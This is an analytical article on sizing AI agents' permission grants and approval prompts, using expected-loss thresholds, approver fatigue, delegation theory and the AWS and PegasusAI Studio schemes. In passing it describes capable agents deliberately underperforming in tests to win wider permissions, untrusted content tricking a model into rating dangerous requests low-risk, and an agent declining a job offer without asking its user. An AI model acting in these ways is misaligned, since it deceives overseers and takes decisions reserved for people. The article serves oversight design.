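A surgeon might spend 15 minutes discussing an operation with a patient. Spending the same amount of time on one invoice would cost 15 dollars if the office manager's time is worth 60 dollars an hour. Suppose again that one 1,840-euro payment in 200 goes wrong. An average of about 9 euros is then at risk per payment, so the discussion would cost more than it could save, counting a euro as a dollar for simplicity. An ordinary prompt costs far less, but people miss many of the bad requests they see.

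### When a prompt pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an action does harm, *L* the loss if it does, *c* the chance that the approver notices and refuses, and *k* the cost of asking. A prompt saves *p* × *L* × *c* on average, so asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*, or equivalently *p* × *L* > *k* ÷ *c*.

The product *p* × *L* is the action's expected loss, and *k* ÷ *c* is the threshold above which asking pays. The agent can take all other actions without a prompt, so the grant is

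*G* = {*a* : *p*(*a*) × *L*(*a*) ≤ *k* ÷ *c*}.

If an approver catches fewer mistakes, the threshold rises and the grant gets wider, because there is less point in asking someone who will say "yes" anyway. The remaining risk then needs another control, such as a spending cap.

The table uses decision times from Hossain and colleagues and catch rates from their study and from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

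| Prompt | Cost of asking | Bad requests caught | Asking pays above an expected loss of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, early in a session (Anthropic) | $0.27 | 17% | $1.60 |
| Ordinary, after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | $0.27 | 5% | $5.40 |
| Ordinary (Hossain and colleagues) | $0.27 | 45% | $0.60 |
| With linked history (Hossain and colleagues) | $0.55 | 75.8% | $0.73 |

The average invoice payment has an expected loss of 9.20 euros, which is above all four thresholds. If only one payment in 2,000 went wrong, the expected loss would be 0.92 euros, and an ordinary prompt would be worthwhile at the 45% catch rate but not at 17%.

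These thresholds are rough. The $1.60 and $5.40 figures combine times from one study with catch rates from another, and Anthropic doesn't report how long its testers took. If they took three seconds, a prompt cost 5 cents and the $1.60 threshold would fall to about 30 cents. The other two thresholds are probably based on too high a catch rate, since half of the requests Hossain and colleagues used were unsafe.

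In that study, the ordinary prompt has a lower threshold than the fuller one, but it isn't necessarily better, because the threshold only shows when a prompt is better than none. The fuller prompt costs 28 cents more than the ordinary one and catches another 31% of bad requests, so it is worth the extra money when the expected loss is above about 91 cents.

People who saw the fuller prompt also refused 14% of harmless requests. If each wrong refusal wastes a minute and most requests are harmless, these refusals add about 14 cents to the cost of asking and raise the threshold from $0.73 to about $0.92.

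### Attention as a shared budget

The calculation so far treats each request separately, but all requests draw on the same person's attention. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in a session. The first 55 are harmless, and the last five have an expected loss of 20 dollars each.

| | Cost of attention | Bad requests caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 60 | $16 | 5% | $5 |
| Ask about the last five | $1.40 | 17% | $17 |

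Asking about all 60 actions costs about 12 times as much as asking about only the five risky ones, and prevents less than a third of the loss. The order also matters, because if the risky actions came first, asking about all 60 would save 17 dollars, barely more than it costs.

A prompt therefore has a second cost, which is the attention it takes from later ones. If each prompt lowers the catch rate by *d*, and the later requests have a total expected loss of *R*, the full cost of asking is

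*k* + *d* × *R*.

In the example, the catch rate falls by 12 percentage points over 55 prompts, or about 0.22 points per prompt. With 100 dollars of expected loss still to come, each harmless prompt costs 22 cents in addition to 27 cents of time. This assumes that the prompts caused the decline, which Anthropic's figures can't establish.

When several agents send requests to the same person, the limit on how many that person can review applies to all the agents combined. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. If three agents each send a manager 20 requests, the manager has 60 to answer, so software that counts prompts separately for each agent will underestimate the load.

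When the agent can redo its work, the approver can also save attention by checking several steps at once. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when to schedule these checks. Each check takes time, but a mistake that goes unnoticed takes longer to find and forces the agent to redo every step after it. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*, the whole task succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. An eight-step shopping task with 87.5% success per step therefore has a 34% chance of succeeding. The method works backward from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected time.

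In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred the checkpoints. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early but added 4.5% when it made it late. But the comparison seems to cover only tasks in which the agent made a mistake, and in a faultless task the extra checks would only have added time.

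The method also counts only time, so it rates sending an email to the wrong person as no worse than putting the wrong item in a shopping cart if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest including harms other than lost time and exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

### Where the calculation fails

For most actions, nobody knows *p*. One response is to ignore probabilities and minimize the worst possible regret, the gap between the actual result and the best one available. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) does this for the general problem of how much freedom to give an agent.

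For a single prompt, asking wastes *k* if the action is harmless, and not asking gives up an expected saving of *c* × *L* − *k* if it is harmful. Asking therefore has the smaller worst-case regret whenever *c* × *L* > 2*k*, which at a 17% catch rate means any possible loss above about $3.20. Nearly every payment could lead to a loss that large, however unlikely, so the manager would go back to approving forty invoices one by one. The best rule in *Delegation without Priors* is partly random, and the equivalent for approvals might be spot checks.

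A threshold based on expected loss can also let through catastrophic risks. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars has an expected loss of one dollar, which is below the $1.60 threshold, but a small company might not survive the loss. Asking for approval wouldn't help much, since an approver who catches 17% of bad requests leaves 83% of the risk in place. Limiting what the agent can reach, or delaying the action so that somebody can undo it, would be better.

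An approval prompt is useless if it doesn't show the harm. When a routine command deletes database tables because of code the approver can't see, *c* is close to zero, and no expected loss is large enough to justify asking. The calculation then favors letting the command run, even though it would be more sensible to test it on a copy of the database or block it.

*L* can also omit losses to other people, such as the employees whose salaries an agent sends to an outside service. Including those losses wouldn't give the manager the right to accept them on the employees' behalf.

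Some decisions belong to a person even if the agent would decide well. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that its user would refuse a job offer, and turns it down without asking. The expected loss is zero, so by that measure the agent had no reason to ask, yet most people would be angry. Surgery without consent is battery for much the same reason. Users have to name such decisions separately, because estimates of harm won't identify them.

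### How much freedom economists would give an agent

Economists have a theory of how a *principal* should delegate to an agent that knows more but wants something slightly different. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1978 dissertation. In his framework, the principal chooses a set of permitted actions and the agent picks one, which is the same structure as a grant. Holmström showed that the agent should get more discretion as its preferences come closer to the principal's. According to *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the best set is a single interval, such as "anything up to this limit", when the two are sufficiently aligned.

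In a textbook case, the right amount to spend on a repair is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 euros. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to spend *b* euros more, and the manager's loss grows with the square of the gap between the amount spent and the right amount. The manager's best spending limit is then 1,000 − *b* euros, as long as *b* is less than 500.

| The agent overspends by | Best limit | The limit matters when the right amount is above |
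|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 1,000 euros | Never |
| 100 euros | 900 euros | 800 euros |
| 300 euros | 700 euros | 400 euros |
| 500 euros or more | No choice: always spend 500 euros | Always |

The best limit equals the average right amount in the cases where it constrains the agent. With a 100-euro bias, the right amounts in those cases run from 800 to 1,000 euros, and their average is 900. If repairs could cost up to 2,000 euros, an agent with a 300-euro bias should get a limit of 1,700. This limit is higher despite the larger bias because the manager knows less about the right amount, which makes the agent's knowledge more useful.

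The same theory explains what happens when the manager keeps the right to decide but stops reading. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal who doesn't know enough to judge a proposal will approve it if the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's own, and the agent then has the real authority.

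In their basic model, the principal is well informed with probability *E* and chooses the best project, which is worth *B*. Otherwise, the principal approves the agent's proposal. The agent has a useful one with probability *e*, and it is worth a fraction *α* of *B* on average. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the principal can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

Suppose *B* is 100, *e* is 0.8, and overload reduces *E* from 0.6 to 0.1. The expected value then falls from 89 to 75 with a well-aligned agent (*α* = 0.9), and from 70 to 32 with a poorly aligned one (*α* = 0.3). An overloaded manager should therefore save attention for the decisions where the agent's interests or judgment are most doubtful.

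Aghion and Tirole also argue for giving up formal authority in some cases, because employees put more effort into finding good projects if the boss can't overrule them. It's unclear whether this applies to an AI agent, which may work just as hard either way.

An agent that shares its principal's goals can still need limits, because its beliefs may differ. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers this case. Delegating every possible decision makes sense only if the principal *totally trusts* the agent. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal also expects it to be at least *t*. Weaker conditions are enough for delegating particular kinds of decisions. For example, a manager might trust an agent to match invoices to orders but not to judge whether a new bank account is genuine.

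Testing an agent before widening its grant doesn't always help. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study agents that can hide their abilities in a test but can't fake abilities they lack. If more capable agents are also better aligned, the designer can use test results to set permissions and do as well as if the agent's abilities and aims were known. If more capable agents are worse aligned, testing doesn't help, and the best option is to offer every agent the same permissions, because a capable agent could otherwise do badly on purpose to get the wider permissions meant for weaker ones. So good test results justify a wider grant only if there is some reason to think that more capable agents are also better aligned.

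### Four questions and a procedure

Nobody can measure an agent's bias in euros, so in practice a width has to depend on things people can check before the action. Four are especially useful:

- *Reversibility*: can someone undo the action completely, and how soon?
- *Reach*: how many people, files or accounts does it affect, and does anything leave the company?
- *Novelty*: has the approver accepted this recipient, account or kind of action before?
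- *Source*: did the approver ask for the action, did the agent think of it, or did it come from something the agent read?

Reversibility and reach mostly help estimate *L*, while novelty and source help estimate *p*. Anthropic's scale for harm in real sessions uses reversibility and reach, with overwriting a scratch file scored 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Huang and Zhou (2026) also sort actions by reversibility and impact in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, to decide which to deny, allow or send to a person. They warn that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become hard to maintain.

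The procedure below combines these questions with the cost calculation:

1. Find out what the action will change, send or reveal. If the call doesn't show this, rehearse it on a copy or assume the worst.
2. Look for reasons to set the calculation aside. Block the action if it could cause a loss the company can't absorb. Ask if the user has reserved the decision, and get consent from anyone else whose consent it needs.
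3. Make the action easier to undo if possible, for example by saving a draft or delaying a deletion.
4. Trace the request. If it came from an email, a web page or an invoice, treat it as a proposal and ask.
5. Estimate the expected loss. If it is below the threshold, approve a class limited to the resources, recipients and amounts behind the estimate. If it is above, require approval of the exact action.
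6. Cap the number of uses, the total amount and the duration of each class. Then count the prompts that remain, and batch them if there are too many.

Applied to four steps of the invoice task, with invented chances and losses, it gives these results:

| Step | Reversibility and reach | Novelty and source | Expected loss | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the March invoices | Nothing leaves the company | Routine; the manager asked | 1 in 10,000 × €500 = €0.05 | Class: this folder only |
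| Email a supplier about a missing invoice | Can't be unsent; one recipient | Known address; the agent's idea | 1 in 500 × €200 = €0.40 | Class: listed addresses, invoice requests only |
| Pay a bill that matches an order | Hard to recover; one payee | Known account; the manager asked | 1 in 5,000 × €1,840 = €0.37 | Class: matched bills, with caps |
| Pay a bill that names a new account | Hard to recover; one payee | New account; taken from the invoice | 1 in 20 × €1,840 = €92 | Exact payment, after phoning the supplier |

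The two payments are for the same amount but need different widths, because the new account makes fraud much more likely. An average rate for all payments, such as one in 200, would hide this difference. The class for matched bills also depends on the estimated error rate. If more than about one matched bill in 2,500 goes wrong, the expected loss exceeds $0.73 and the fuller prompt becomes worthwhile.

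Someone also has to write the class rule, which costs two dollars if it takes two minutes. Each payment without an ordinary prompt saves 27 cents of the manager's time but gives up about 6 cents of protection (17% of 37 cents), so the rule pays for itself after ten payments. A company with forty invoices a month should write the rule, but exact approval is simpler for three invoices.

### Two published schemes

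AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts actions into tiers by risk in its guidance for companies that build agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of PegasusAI Studio, where agents prepare large scientific computing jobs called workflows.

| | AWS | PegasusAI Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | No prompt | No prompt |
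| Ordinary changes | One reviewer for low-risk changes | No prompt in the user's workflow and data folders; a prompt elsewhere in the home folder |
| Most serious actions | Stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages | A prompt every time the agent submits a workflow |
| Standing permissions | Only for a specific command, form of arguments or resource | Users can turn off prompts for routine commands, but not for submissions |

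Both schemes let agents read freely, and they differ most on ordinary changes. AWS would have someone review even a low-risk edit, whereas PegasusAI Studio decides by folder. If an edit in the user's own folder is easy to undo, the cost calculation favors PegasusAI Studio's approach. AWS also puts all payments in the strictest group, regardless of amount. A two-euro payment with a one-in-200 chance of error has an expected loss of one cent, so reviewing it would cost far more than it saves.

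AWS recommends using fixed rules to set a request's risk tier, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be tricked into rating a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules can also factor in how often requests arrive, the time of day and recent anomalies. For lasting permissions, AWS advises excluding high-risk actions or having someone reconfirm them at set intervals.

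Neither scheme has data to support its cut-offs, though AWS tells companies to look for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust the tiers. Thareja and colleagues write that "autonomy must follow evidence", and they haven't moved any class of actions to their fully automatic level. Their platform records what happens after a workflow fails and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it, but they had not yet collected any answers. Those answers will measure whether the agent is useful, not whether the user would have refused any of its unprompted actions.

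To support a cut-off, a company would need to check a random sample of the actions its agent takes without asking. This is slow when harm is rare. If *n* sampled actions include no harmful ones, the chance of harm is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one matched bill in 2,500 goes wrong would therefore require 7,500 payments without a bad one. A company that pays forty invoices a month would need more than 15 years to make that many. A platform with thousands of customers could collect them in days, if the customers agreed to share their records.
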